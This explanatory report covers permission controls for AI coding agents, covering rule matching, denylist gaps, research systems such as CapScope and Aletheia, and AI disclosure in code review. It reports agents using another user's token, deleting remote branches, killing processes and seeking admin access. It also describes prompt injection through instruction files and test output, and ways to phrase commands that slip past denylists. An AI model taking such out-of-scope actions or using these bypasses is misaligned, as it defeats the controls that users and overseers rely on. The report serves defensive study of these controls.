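# Limiting the permissions of AI agents in software and engineering work, and disclosing AI use

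## What AI agents can do in an engineering project

In software work, an AI agent is a language model that completes tasks by using tools to edit files, run commands and take other actions. Earlier coding assistants suggested code, and a programmer decided whether to paste it in. An agent makes the change itself, runs the program to test it, and tries again if the change does not work. Two widely used agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

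Developers' use of AI agents has grown quickly. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). Between May and July 2026, 90% of respondents used agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports lower daily use, at 37% in April, up from 14% in 2025. Its respondents included students and academic researchers, so the growth is more certain than the level of use.

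Teams that adopt agents have to decide what an agent may read, change and run, and what to tell the people who receive the work about how it was produced. Both decisions depend on who authorised an action or a piece of work and who is responsible for it.

### From a request to a merged change

Suppose the login code of a web application has a bug and three automated tests fail. The project is stored in a repository, a folder of files with their full change history, which developers copy between their own machines and a hosting service such as GitHub. A developer opens Claude Code in that folder and asks it to fix the failing tests.

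The model only produces text and cannot run anything itself. Some of that text is a tool call, a request for the surrounding program to carry out one action. This program, called the harness, passes tool calls to the computer and applies permissions. Claude Code and Codex are both harnesses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call. The harness executes each call, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model stops making calls.

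Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code, works through a bug almost identical to this one. The model first runs the tests through the shell, the program that passes typed commands to the operating system, and three tests fail. It then reads two files, the login code and its tests. Next it edits the login code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it writes a sentence reporting the fix, without a tool call, and the loop ends. The model makes five tool calls in total, one of which changes a file. A larger job can take dozens of calls.

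So far everything has happened on the developer's own machine. To share the fix, the agent first records it as a commit, a saved step in the repository's history with a short message. The message may end in trailers, which are structured lines such as Signed-off-by or Assisted-by. The agent then sends the commit to GitHub on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged. There it opens a pull request, which submits the change for review before anyone merges it. To send the commit and open the pull request, the agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a service.

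The pull request usually starts a build pipeline, a series of automated jobs that build and test the program on other computers. A reviewer, normally another developer, reads the changed lines and approves them or asks for corrections. After the merge, the pipeline may install the new version on the production system, the live copy that customers use and that holds their data.

Mistakes get harder to undo along this path. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the developer can restore it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that these snapshots cannot cover databases, deployments or other remote systems. An agent can reach such systems without review, either from the shell or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling outside tools and services.

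### Why the agent starts with the developer's access

Operating systems grant access by user account. A program that a developer starts runs under the developer's account, as does every program it starts. The harness is one such program, so unless somebody sets a limit, the commands it runs can do whatever the developer's own commands can do. Anthropic tells users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

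An agent running on a developer's machine may also be able to use the developer's credentials. Developers' machines tend to hold tokens in configuration files and in environment variables, which are named settings that a shell passes to the programs it starts. A remote service that receives a valid token ordinarily cannot tell whether a person or an agent sent it. A developer who asks an agent to repair the login page may therefore also have given it the means to delete a colleague's branch or alter the customer database, without deciding to.

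Least privilege is the old security principle that a program gets only the access its task needs. An agent fixing a login bug would get the project folder, the test command, and permission to push one branch and open one pull request. It would have no access to the production database.

The maker of ordinary software, such as a phone app, can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, because the software has a fixed purpose. An agent's purpose changes with each request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, that the work is done. Least privilege here means access to that issue, the right to write in its comment box, and nothing else in GitLab or the browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the request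 arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right policy changes, and by then the agent's conversation may contain outside text that nobody has vetted. Broad standing access avoids the work of setting permissions for each request, which partly explains why people settle for it.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

Broad access does harm only when an agent misuses it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why one might:

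- Overeagerness: the agent understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve.
- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
- Prompt injection: text planted in material the agent reads, such as a file or web page, redirects it towards an attacker's purpose.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic reported, when it published the list, that it was not seeing this in practice.

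According to the company's internal incident log, one agent deleted branches on the remote host after misinterpreting an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure or contents) on a production database.

Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness, a label that fits the branch deletion only loosely. In an example adapted from the log, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the remote branches, selects some by a name pattern and issues the command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent could have taken too much initiative or simply misunderstood the request. Another example looks more like an honest mistake. Told to "cancel my job", an agent searched the cluster, picked the job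 with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have been someone else's. Telling the two causes apart would require knowing what the agent believed, and a list of commands is not enough to establish that.

Anthropic points out that the defence is the same in all four cases, which is to block the action. It is therefore useful to have a neutral term, out-of-scope action, for any action beyond what the user authorised, whatever its cause. The cause does matter for prevention. Clearer labels on who owns which branch would help an agent that is confused about ownership, but would do little to stop one that correctly identifies the owner and acts anyway.

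Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's tested behaviour, describes cases in which the agent took actions its user had not asked for. During internal trials, a user asked it to open a pull request, but it was not logged in to GitHub. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system, found a misplaced token that it recognised as another user's, and used it. On another occasion, it used a feature of an internal tool in an unsupported way by setting a variable whose name included DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED. When one process it had launched appeared to be broken, it shut down every process the user had running on that system.

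More recent incidents follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors. A third, assigned to set up read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. All three were stopped by a permission checker, a separate model that approves or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds cases on outside websites, which the company says had minimal real-world impact.

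All of this is one company's account of its own models, and much of it comes from staff who reported what struck them. It is good evidence that such actions happen, but weak evidence of how often they do. Anthropic came closest to measuring a rate in the Opus 4.6 system card, for which it ran an automated monitor over about a tenth of the model's actions in internal coding work. The monitor found "occasional incidents" of the same kinds, but Anthropic gave no count.

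### What the agent can touch, and when it must ask

*Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, reduces permission systems to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask?

A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on the files, network and privileges a process can use. It holds even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. An approval prompt is a request that a person allow or refuse one proposed action. Permission rules are settings that allow, block or require approval for tool calls matching a pattern, so they can both restrict what an agent can access and determine when it must ask.

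Default sandbox and approval settings differ between products. According to the UT Austin account, a new installation of Codex lets the agent write only within the project's workspace, and a separate setting controls when it asks for approval. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but it is off unless the user turns it on. In manual mode, Claude Code waits for a person's approval before editing files or running shell commands. Current versions instead start in auto mode, where a permission checker reviews most actions. Anthropic justified this change partly by citing approval fatigue, the tendency of people to click through prompts without reading them.

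Answering only one of the questions leaves a gap, as the login bug example shows. To open the pull request, the agent needs a credential that can push to GitHub, and in many set-ups that credential can also delete remote branches. In those set-ups, a boundary that permits the task also permits the accident in Anthropic's log, so a check on the particular action has to distinguish a push from a deletion. Approval alone leaves a different gap, because a developer who approves "run the tests" approves only the command, and the test script can then do anything the developer's account permits. UT Austin notes that the rules in Claude Code do not constrain what a shell command does once it is running.

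Any check on actions, by a person or a model, can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of dangerous or out-of-scope actions it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions it stops. A check that refuses everything has a miss rate of zero but is unusable because it also stops all legitimate work.

Many teams also write limits into an instruction file in the project, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the model reads at the start of a session. An instruction such as "Never touch production" makes an out-of-scope action less likely but does not block it. In a suite of more than a hundred coding scenarios, Anthropic found that extra prompting to follow instructions and check with the user when uncertain noticeably improved Opus 4.6's safety scores. But in tests where the model operated graphical programs and the task was impossible as specified,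 it kept inventing workarounds even when its instructions discouraged them. Teams therefore need a separate control to stop the actions that instructions fail to prevent.

### Why the recipient may want to know

The reviewer of the pull request for the login bug sees the changed lines and a description. Claude Code saves the record of what the agent read, ran and tried in a session file on the developer's machine. The changed lines may not show whether the developer read them before submitting.

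That matters because code review developed around human authors. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, describe three traditional assumptions of open-source projects: a patch has a human author who understands it, someone can vouch for where it came from, and the contributor's effort justifies the reviewer's scarce and often unpaid attention. The Developer Certificate of Origin, a contributor's signed statement of the right to submit the code, makes the second assumption explicit. An agent can produce a plausible patch in minutes for someone who could not explain any of it. The reviewer then does the work of understanding the patch, which the contributor skipped.

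AI disclosure means telling someone who relies on a piece of work that AI was used to make it. This lets a reviewer adjust, for example by asking the contributor how the fix works or by checking the tests more closely. A project can ask for disclosure and still accept the work. Hora and colleagues classified 281 project policies on AI and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose it.

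A software client is less involved in the work than a reviewer and may never read the code. Even if the software works, the client is likely to still need to ask whether confidential material went to an outside model provider, who checked the result, and who will fix it if it fails.

Some disclosure happens automatically. Claude Code can add a Co-Authored-By trailer to the commits it makes, but developers can change or remove it, so a missing trailer is weak evidence that no agent was used. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, searched nearly 13,000 recently created projects for such traces and for agents' configuration files, and estimated that 72% to 76% had adopted coding agents. They saw strong signs that their method missed some use. A reviewer on a new project could therefore reasonably assume that an agent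 helped write the code, even without a trailer, but would still have to ask how much of the change the agent wrote and whether anyone understood it before passing it on.

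## Permission rules: allow, ask and deny

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets a matching tool call run without approval, an ask rule makes the harness prompt the user, and a deny rule blocks the call. The harness enforces all three in ordinary code before the action runs, so they do not depend on the model following instructions. The model may still request the same action in a form that no rule covers.

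### How the harness decides

For each tool call, the harness receives the name of a tool and its inputs. One example is the shell tool, which Claude Code calls Bash, with the text `npm test`. Anthropic documents several things that a rule can match:

- A tool: `Bash` covers every shell command.
- Command text: `Bash(git push *)` covers commands that begin with `git push`, because the asterisk stands for any text.
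- A file path: `Read(.env)` covers any file of that name in the working folder or below it.
- A web domain: `WebFetch(domain:github.com)` covers pages fetched from that host.
- A connected service: `mcp__github__*` covers every tool from an MCP server named github.

The harness first splits a compound shell command into its parts and strips simple wrappers, such as a time limit. It then checks the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a rule checked later is more specific. If a team denies every command that begins with `aws`, the program for controlling Amazon's cloud, an allow rule for the harmless `aws s3 ls` has no effect. The harness blocks a compound command if any part is denied, and runs it without a prompt only if every part is allowed.

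If no rule matches a tool call, the permission mode determines what happens to the call. Manual mode prompts the user unless the call is one of a built-in set of read-only commands such as `ls`, while auto mode generally passes the call to the permission checker. If a rule denies a whole tool, Claude Code blocks its calls and also removes it from the list of tools that the model receives.

Codex follows a similar order. Its rules match the first words of a command, and OpenAI states that the most restrictive decision applies when several rules match. Its allow decision does more than Claude Code's because it runs the command outside the sandbox. Codex can also filter network traffic by domain, where a deny rule always overrides an allow rule, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

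### Combining personal, project and company rules

Claude Code reads rules from several files. A developer's user settings apply to all their projects. A shared project file is stored in the repository, so everyone who copies the repository gets it, and a local file holds one developer's exceptions for one project. An organisation can add managed settings from a central console or through its device management.

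For a setting with a single value, such as the choice of model, Claude Code uses the value from the highest-ranking source. Managed settings rank first, followed by the command line, the local file, the shared project file and the user settings. For permission lists, Claude Code instead pools the rules from every source and applies them in the order deny, ask, allow. A deny rule in either the project's or the developer's settings therefore blocks an action that the other allows. Administrators can exclude developers' own rules by making managed settings the only source.

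A downloaded repository could contain allow rules that help an attacker, so Claude Code doesn't apply a project's allow rules until the user accepts a dialog that lists them. It applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately because they only add restrictions. However, if the session has neither managed settings nor a company login, a mod (an add-on that can answer permission checks) can approve a call that a deny rule would block.

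Developers can add rules without opening a file. If a developer answers a prompt for `npm test` with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow rule for `npm test *` in the local file. The rule then applies to every later session in that repository.

### A rule set for the login project

Suppose the team with the login bug adds these rules to the shared project file:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
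    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "Bash(git commit *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny":  ["Bash(rm *)", "Read(.env)"]
  }
}
```

The agent may run the tests and save commits freely, must ask before sending anything to GitHub, and may not use the `rm` command to delete files or open `.env`, which holds passwords. The developer's user settings contain one more rule, `Bash(git *)`, which allows every git command. In manual mode with no sandbox, five commands would have these outcomes:

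| Command | Matching rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Allow `npm test *` | Runs |
| `git push origin fix-login` | Ask `git push *`, allow `git *` | Prompts the developer |
| `npm test && rm -rf build` | Allow for the first part, deny for the second | Blocked |
| `cat .env` | Deny `Read(.env)` | Blocked |
| `git -C . push origin fix-login` | Allow `git *` | Runs without a prompt |

The fourth command uses the shell to print the password file, but Claude Code recognises `cat` as a way of reading files and applies the path rule. The fifth does the same thing as the second, with an extra option and a dot that tell git to work in the current folder. Because the command does not begin with `git push`, the team's ask rule does not match, and the developer's general allow rule lets it through. Without that allow rule, no rule would match, and Claude Code would prompt in manual mode.

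### Why matching the text does not control the effect

A Bash rule checks only a command's text, and many differently worded commands can have the same effect. Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments are especially fragile. For example, a rule meant to limit `curl`, a program that downloads data from URLs, to GitHub URLs fails to match if an option comes before the URL or if the command stores the URL in a variable.

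Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how often denylists, the lists of commands that a project forbids, leave gaps of this kind. They collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or the open-source agent OpenCode, and examined seven file operations, including reading, writing, copying and deleting. A language model proposed commands for each operation, and the researchers ran each command in a sandbox to check whether it worked. They counted a denylist as fragile for an operation if it blocked at least one command that performed the operation but missed another.

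Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the operation. One project's list stopped six common commands from printing its password files but did not block the standard commands for copying and comparing files, which can also print them. Less popular commands were more likely to be missing from the lists, which suggests that the people who wrote them had not thought of those commands. Commands with several uses were also missing from more lists, perhaps because the writers wanted to keep them for legitimate work. Completing the lists by hand would be impractical, since fully blocking file reading would require adding 217 commands on average.

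These figures describe what an attacker could do after reading the list and gaining control of the agent's commands. An agent that nobody has hijacked will often use the ordinary command that the rule covers. Chen and Lin also inferred each list's purpose from the commands it blocked, so a team that denied one editing command because it preferred another tool would count as trying to prevent all writing. Each bypass worked when the researchers ran it, but it is less certain what share of teams have a serious gap in the protection they intended.

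Listing the commands an agent may run (an allowlist) is safer than listing those it may not, because a command nobody anticipated then leads to a prompt or a refusal. OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, recommends allowlists in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*. An allowlist loses this advantage if one of its entries is very broad.

### Why "any Python command" means any command

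Allowing `Bash(python *)` to avoid approving each Python script amounts to giving the agent full shell access. The rule checks only that the command begins with `python`, and the rest of the command can contain any code for Python to run. That code can delete files, send data over the network or start other programs, including ones listed in the deny rules. Allowing one named script is much narrower, provided the agent cannot edit that script.

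Broad rules of this kind are common. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for the shell by hand, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node. Anthropic does not make clear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote an allow rule had in effect allowed every shell command. If they are shares of those with a rule, about half of that group had done so, or roughly 24% of all active users.

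Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to let arbitrary code run, so those commands go to the permission checker. The rules return when the user switches to another mode. Claude Code identifies these rules using a list of commands that can run arbitrary code. Chen and Lin found that this list was also incomplete because it omitted a standard text-processing program that can start a shell. They reported the gap to Anthropic.

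OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command that began with `python`, but it gives no percentage. Codex runs allowed commands outside the sandbox, so such a rule removes both the approval prompt and the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex session with no sandbox and no approvals.

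### Sentences in instruction files

An instruction such as "Never run npm publish" in CLAUDE.md only influences the model, whereas a deny rule for that command blocks it in its usual form. A developer can't tell from the file which instructions are also enforced by a permission rule.

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, studied how many of the security rules written in CLAUDE.md files could be enforced by Claude Code's built-in controls. Yan collected these files from 481 public repositories, split them into lines and sentences, and kept the 4,661 segments that contained words such as "must", "never" or "ask before". A language model marked 870 of these as security-related, meaning that ignoring them could cause a security or privacy harm. It also classified them by whether a built-in control, such as a permission rule or sandbox setting, could enforce the same rule without extra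 code. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 segments without seeing the model's labels.

Only about 4–16% of the security rules had a matching control. The higher figure is based on the model's labels. The lower one, 4.4%, is based on the practitioners' labels under a strict standard, which required the control to cover the whole rule, including any conditions. "Do not run rails credentials" met that standard because a deny rule can block the command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" did not, because no built-in control searches commits for secrets. Permission rules also cannot express a condition such as publishing a package only when the team is making a release.

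The percentages apply only to the rules that the word search found. One practitioner read 50 of the files in full and identified 95 security rules, of which the search had found 63 (66.3%). The sample also leans towards small, recent projects, and the model's estimate rose to 25.1% on a second collection of files. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but most rules had no match in every estimate.

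A match means only that a suitable control exists. Yan did not check whether teams had turned it on, and most of the matches the model found were deny rules, which are prone to the gaps that Chen and Lin measured. A rule without a match may still be enforced elsewhere, for instance by an automated check in the build pipeline.

Yan introduces the study with two earlier results and credits both to Rashidi's review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). The first is Chen and Lin's range of 69.0–98.6%. Yan applies it to "shipped" denylists, but the lists came from users' projects, not the agents' makers. The second is that out-of-scope actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% after a sentence declaring the permitted scope was removed.

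That result comes from Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, who removed the statement from the user's request, not from an instruction file. They gave Claude Code two versions of 76 harmless tasks, which differed only in whether the request stated what the agent had permission to do. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains both rubbish and the only copy of some production passwords.

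With the model GLM-4.6, the agent overstepped in none of the tasks when the block was present and in 17.1% when it was absent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the block raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8%. The researchers had picked these tasks by hand. In a larger test that also varied the wording, the files and other features, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Stating the scope changes what agents do, but how much depends heavily on the task.

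*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports a stronger result. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (another coding agent) were each given 128 tasks, and 13, 54 and 24 of these, respectively, ended with out-of-scope changes. After the researchers added scope statements to the requests, none did. Both experiments put the limit next to the task, so a line deep in a long CLAUDE.md file may have less influence.

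Instruction files shape an agent's behaviour in every session, so they are also a worthwhile target for attackers. OWASP advises teams to review changes to these files as strictly as changes to the build pipeline, and not to let an agent edit its own instructions without explicit approval. Codex's default sandbox keeps the project's `.codex` folder read-only because an agent that could rewrite its own configuration could loosen its limits.

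### Hooks and role tiers

Teams can write hooks to enforce some of the rules that patterns cannot express. A hook is a program that the harness runs at a set point. Claude Code can run one before a tool call, and the hook can block the call, force a permission prompt or skip the prompt. A hook's block overrides an allow rule, but its approval does not override a deny or ask rule. In Yan's study, the model estimated that added code of this kind could check about half of the 870 security rules, but nobody verified that estimate.

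A hook can inspect more than the command text. For the login project, it could block `git commit` if the changes contain what looks like an access key, or block `npm publish` unless the repository is on its release branch. A hook that only searches commands for forbidden words has the same weakness as a denylist. Teams need operating-system enforcement for limits that must hold however a command is written.

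*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) combines hooks with fixed role tiers. The hooks screen commands for patterns from past attacks on software suppliers, such as sending a downloaded script straight into a shell. A second scan checks the lines a coding agent has added, and the system keeps that phase of work open until the scan is clean.

The tiers set which tools each agent gets, according to its role:

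- Read-only agents explore and review code, with no shell.
- Scribes write documents within declared folders, also with no shell.
- Operations agents handle git, builds and deployment, with a shell.
- Specialists write and analyse code, with a shell.
- Orchestrators coordinate the others and have unrestricted tools.

The system checks each agent's declared tools against its tier at installation and rejects mismatches. Madatha confirmed that the checks catch planted violations, but has not tested whether they reduce harm in real projects. Enforcement while the agent runs varies by harness. Claude Code rejects tools outside an agent's declared list, but several other products largely or entirely ignore it.

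Few projects declare such limits for their agents. In Madatha's survey of 6,145 agent configuration files on GitHub, fewer than 1% declared any, compared with 33% of the files that define automated GitHub jobs. Madatha treats this as indicative only, because the program that searched for the declarations was unreliable. Teams may also keep their limits elsewhere. Chen and Lin found more than 24,000 repositories with Claude Code denylists.

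The two lowest tiers protect best because they have no shell, so an agent cannot get around a denied command by running an equivalent one. An agent fixing the login bug needs a shell to run the tests, so it would belong to the specialist tier. It would then have the same tools for a one-line fix as for a complete rewrite. Rashidi lists this mismatch, in which an action is "permitted but not intended now", as one of four recurring causes of weak agent security.

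## Working out which permissions a task needs

A team can limit an agent to the access its task needs only if somebody knows what that access is. For the login bug, a developer might list the login code, its tests and the test command. The agent then runs the tests and finds that they fail because a library is out of date. It now needs network access to install a new version and permission to edit the file that lists the project's libraries. Nobody could have worked out from the request that the agent would need either of these.

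People often grant too much access even to software with a fixed purpose. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed. Users also leave much unsaid when they give an agent a task. When Qu and colleagues asked four agents to tidy a folder of rubbish and passwords, each agent kept a different set of files, and three of the four deleted the passwords.

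Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their online services. For 3.2% of the Google tasks and 29.8–33.3% of those on Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft's services, more than one minimal set was sufficient, and the alternatives allowed different operations. Ranking permissions by level often doesn't settle which set to grant. Microsoft assigns the same level to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses at which programs call a service) and one that reaches 11.

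### Who writes the policy and what enforces it

An agent's developer can write one policy for all users. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This would be too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share those details. An administrator can set limits for a whole organisation, as with Claude Code's managed settings. Policies can also differ from user to user, and Michael and Roesner surveyed this third option in 21 research proposals and five commercial agents.

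They divide the work into three stages, and some proposals use more than one method at a stage:

- Specification is what the user provides. Six proposals accept plain language, five offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never", three use security labels, two use structured rules, and one accepts any program code. The other five take no policy from the user.
- Derivation turns that input into the policy the system applies. Nine proposals can use the user's policy exactly as given, and two translate it with ordinary code. In four, a model translates it. In seven, a model predicts the policy from the user's request or other context.
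- Enforcement checks the agent's actions. Twelve proposals use ordinary code, three use a second model, and four have a model write the checking code. Three ask the user to decide during the task. One leaves enforcement to the makers of the connected tools, and one relies on the agent to comply.

A model therefore often decides what a policy contains, even when ordinary code enforces it. None of the 21 proposals defines its rules formally, enforces them with ordinary code and also requires little work from the user. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

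The commercial agents made later changes easier, but they did not always follow the settings a user chose. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to require approval before it created an email draft, and it created one without asking. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, did not let users withdraw an old session's access to a folder. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser it controlled.

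### Progent: rules for tools and their arguments

A rule that names only a tool is often too broad. To fix the login bug, an agent needs to open a pull request, but only in one repository and from one branch. The rules in Progent, a research system first published in 2025, cover both the tool and the arguments in each call.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes how Progent sets permissions for a task. A language model writes an initial policy, and ordinary code checks every tool call against it to decide whether to allow the call. The model can propose changes to the policy during the task. Progent applies a change automatically if it narrows the policy, but a change that widens it needs approval.

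For the login bug, the policy might allow the pull-request tool only if the repository is `web-app` and the branch is `fix-login`. Progent would then block a call that names the right repository but the branch `release`. When the agent discovered the outdated library, the model could propose adding the library file to the policy, and someone would have to approve the change.

The protection depends on how good the first policy and later approvals are. If the agent has read an attacker's text, that text may influence the changes the model proposes, leaving the approval step as the safeguard. For a shell tool, whose argument is a whole command, such rules have the same weakness as denylists.

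Bouras and colleagues tested an arrangement related to Progent, but not Progent itself. A model writes one policy for the task before the agent reads any project files. An attacker's planted instruction still succeeded in 33 of 75 runs, mainly because every agent working on the task shared the same permissions.

### CapScope: separate authority for each agent

On larger jobs, one agent may hand parts of the work to sub-agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and found that sub-agents inherit their parent agent's permissions. A sub-agent that only has to run the project's tests can therefore edit the source code if its parent can.

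Bouras and colleagues built CapScope to give each agent its own permissions. Its inputs are the user's request and the names of the project's files and folders, without their contents. It works in four steps:

1. A model predicts which files the task will need to read or write and which commands it will need to run.
2. The harness checks this list and fixes it as the ceiling for the whole task before any agent reads the project.
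3. When the coordinating agent hands over a subtask, it requests permissions for the sub-agent. The harness drops any that go beyond the ceiling.
4. Before each tool call, the harness checks the permissions of the agent that made it and blocks the call if they do not cover it.

This produces a separate list of permissions for each agent, which the harness stores where the model cannot change it.

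Suppose one sub-agent, the runner, runs the failing login tests, and another, the patcher, edits the code. An attacker has planted a false notice in the test output that a signing key has changed, along with a replacement key. If an agent installs that key, the attacker can forge login tokens. The key is in an ordinary source file, so a typical deny rule would not protect it. A policy for the whole task would also allow the edit, because the repair requires permission to write in that folder. Under CapScope, only the patcher has that permission, so when the runner reads the notice and tries to change the key, the harness blocks the edit.

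The researchers compared four arrangements on five small Python bugs. They planted an unwanted instruction in one of five places: the project's README, its AGENTS.md file, a skill file (a reusable set of instructions), a source comment or the test output. They ran each combination of bug and place three times, so each arrangement had 75 runs.

| Arrangement | Planted action succeeded | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
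|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No added limits | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed denylist | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The denylist made almost no difference because the planted actions were ordinary project operations, such as running a local script. Under CapScope the model still attempted the planted action in 34 runs, so most of the protection came from the harness rather than the model's caution. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues explain that such attacks can succeed when a sub-agent's permissions are wider than its subtask needs, or when planted text leads the coordinating agent to request the permission the attacker wants.

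In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the initial prediction left out permission to write the source file. In another two, the runner worked out the correct edit but the patcher never received it. The other three had passing tests but ran out of time. Refusals probably account for some of the extra time, since the model often retried a blocked action.

The experiment used one model and short repairs, so it provides little evidence about a large migration in which many permission needs emerge late. CapScope, like Claude Code's permission rules, does not control what a command does once it is running, so containing hostile code that the tests load requires a sandbox.

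### Aletheia: removing one permission at a time

Progent and CapScope both start by predicting what the task will need. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead tests each permission by removing it and rerunning the task. It looks for instruction files that request more access than a task needs, which may be a sign that an attacker has altered them.

Aletheia takes an instruction file, a project, a request and a set of functional tests. The tests must be independent of the instruction file, because otherwise the file could make uploading data to an attacker count as part of the job. The environment also supplies a fixed baseline of access for ordinary work, such as editing the source code.

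A model first translates the instruction file into separate permissions. Aletheia runs the task once with all of them, then once for each permission, with only that permission removed. It restores the project before every run, and the agent sees the same instructions each time. A file that requests *n* permissions therefore needs *n* + 1 runs.

Let *A* be everything the agent can do with the full set of permissions, and *A*₋ₚ everything it can do after Aletheia removes permission *p*. Aletheia reports *p* as unnecessary for the task if three conditions hold:

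- The result of the full run passes the tests.
- The result of the run without *p* passes the same tests.
- *A*₋ₚ is strictly smaller than *A*, so the removal took some access away.

The output is a list of unnecessary permissions, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious if the list contains at least one.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a request to rename the function `calculateTotal` to `calculate_total`. The instruction file tells the agent to upload `artifact.tar` to another computer first, using the file-transfer program `scp`. The upload needs three permissions, none of which is in the baseline. Renaming the function needs none of them, so a competent agent should pass the tests in all four runs:

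| Permission removed | Can the upload work? | Rename tests | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Pass | Reference run |
| Read `artifact.tar` | No | Pass | Unnecessary |
| Run `scp` | No | Pass | Unnecessary |
| Connect to the other computer | No | Pass | Unnecessary |

Suppose the file also requests permission to read the whole project folder, which contains `artifact.tar`. Removing the narrower permission changes nothing because the agent can still read the archive through the folder permission, so the third condition fails and Aletheia's test is inconclusive. If the folder permission is removed instead, the agent can still read the archive through the narrower one. Only a run with both permissions removed would show whether the task can succeed without the archive.

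Aletheia may also report permissions as unnecessary because they can substitute for each other. For example, an agent with two editing tools can finish the rename with either one, but removing both could make the task impossible. A team therefore can't safely delete every permission on the list at once. A failed run also doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, since the agent may have chosen a bad plan.

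In the evaluation, Aletheia flagged all 314 files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones (3.5%). Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. Every test used the same rename task and model, GPT-5.5. The attacks involved actions that renaming a function never requires, which made them easier to separate from legitimate needs. A harmless instruction to publish a release would also be unnecessary for a rename, so a team would have to test each file on the kinds of work it is meant to support.

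The method suits a team that wants to vet an instruction file before adopting it. It is less useful for setting permissions on a new task, because it requires tests that define success and at least one completed run of the task with full access.

### Whether models can infer the boundary

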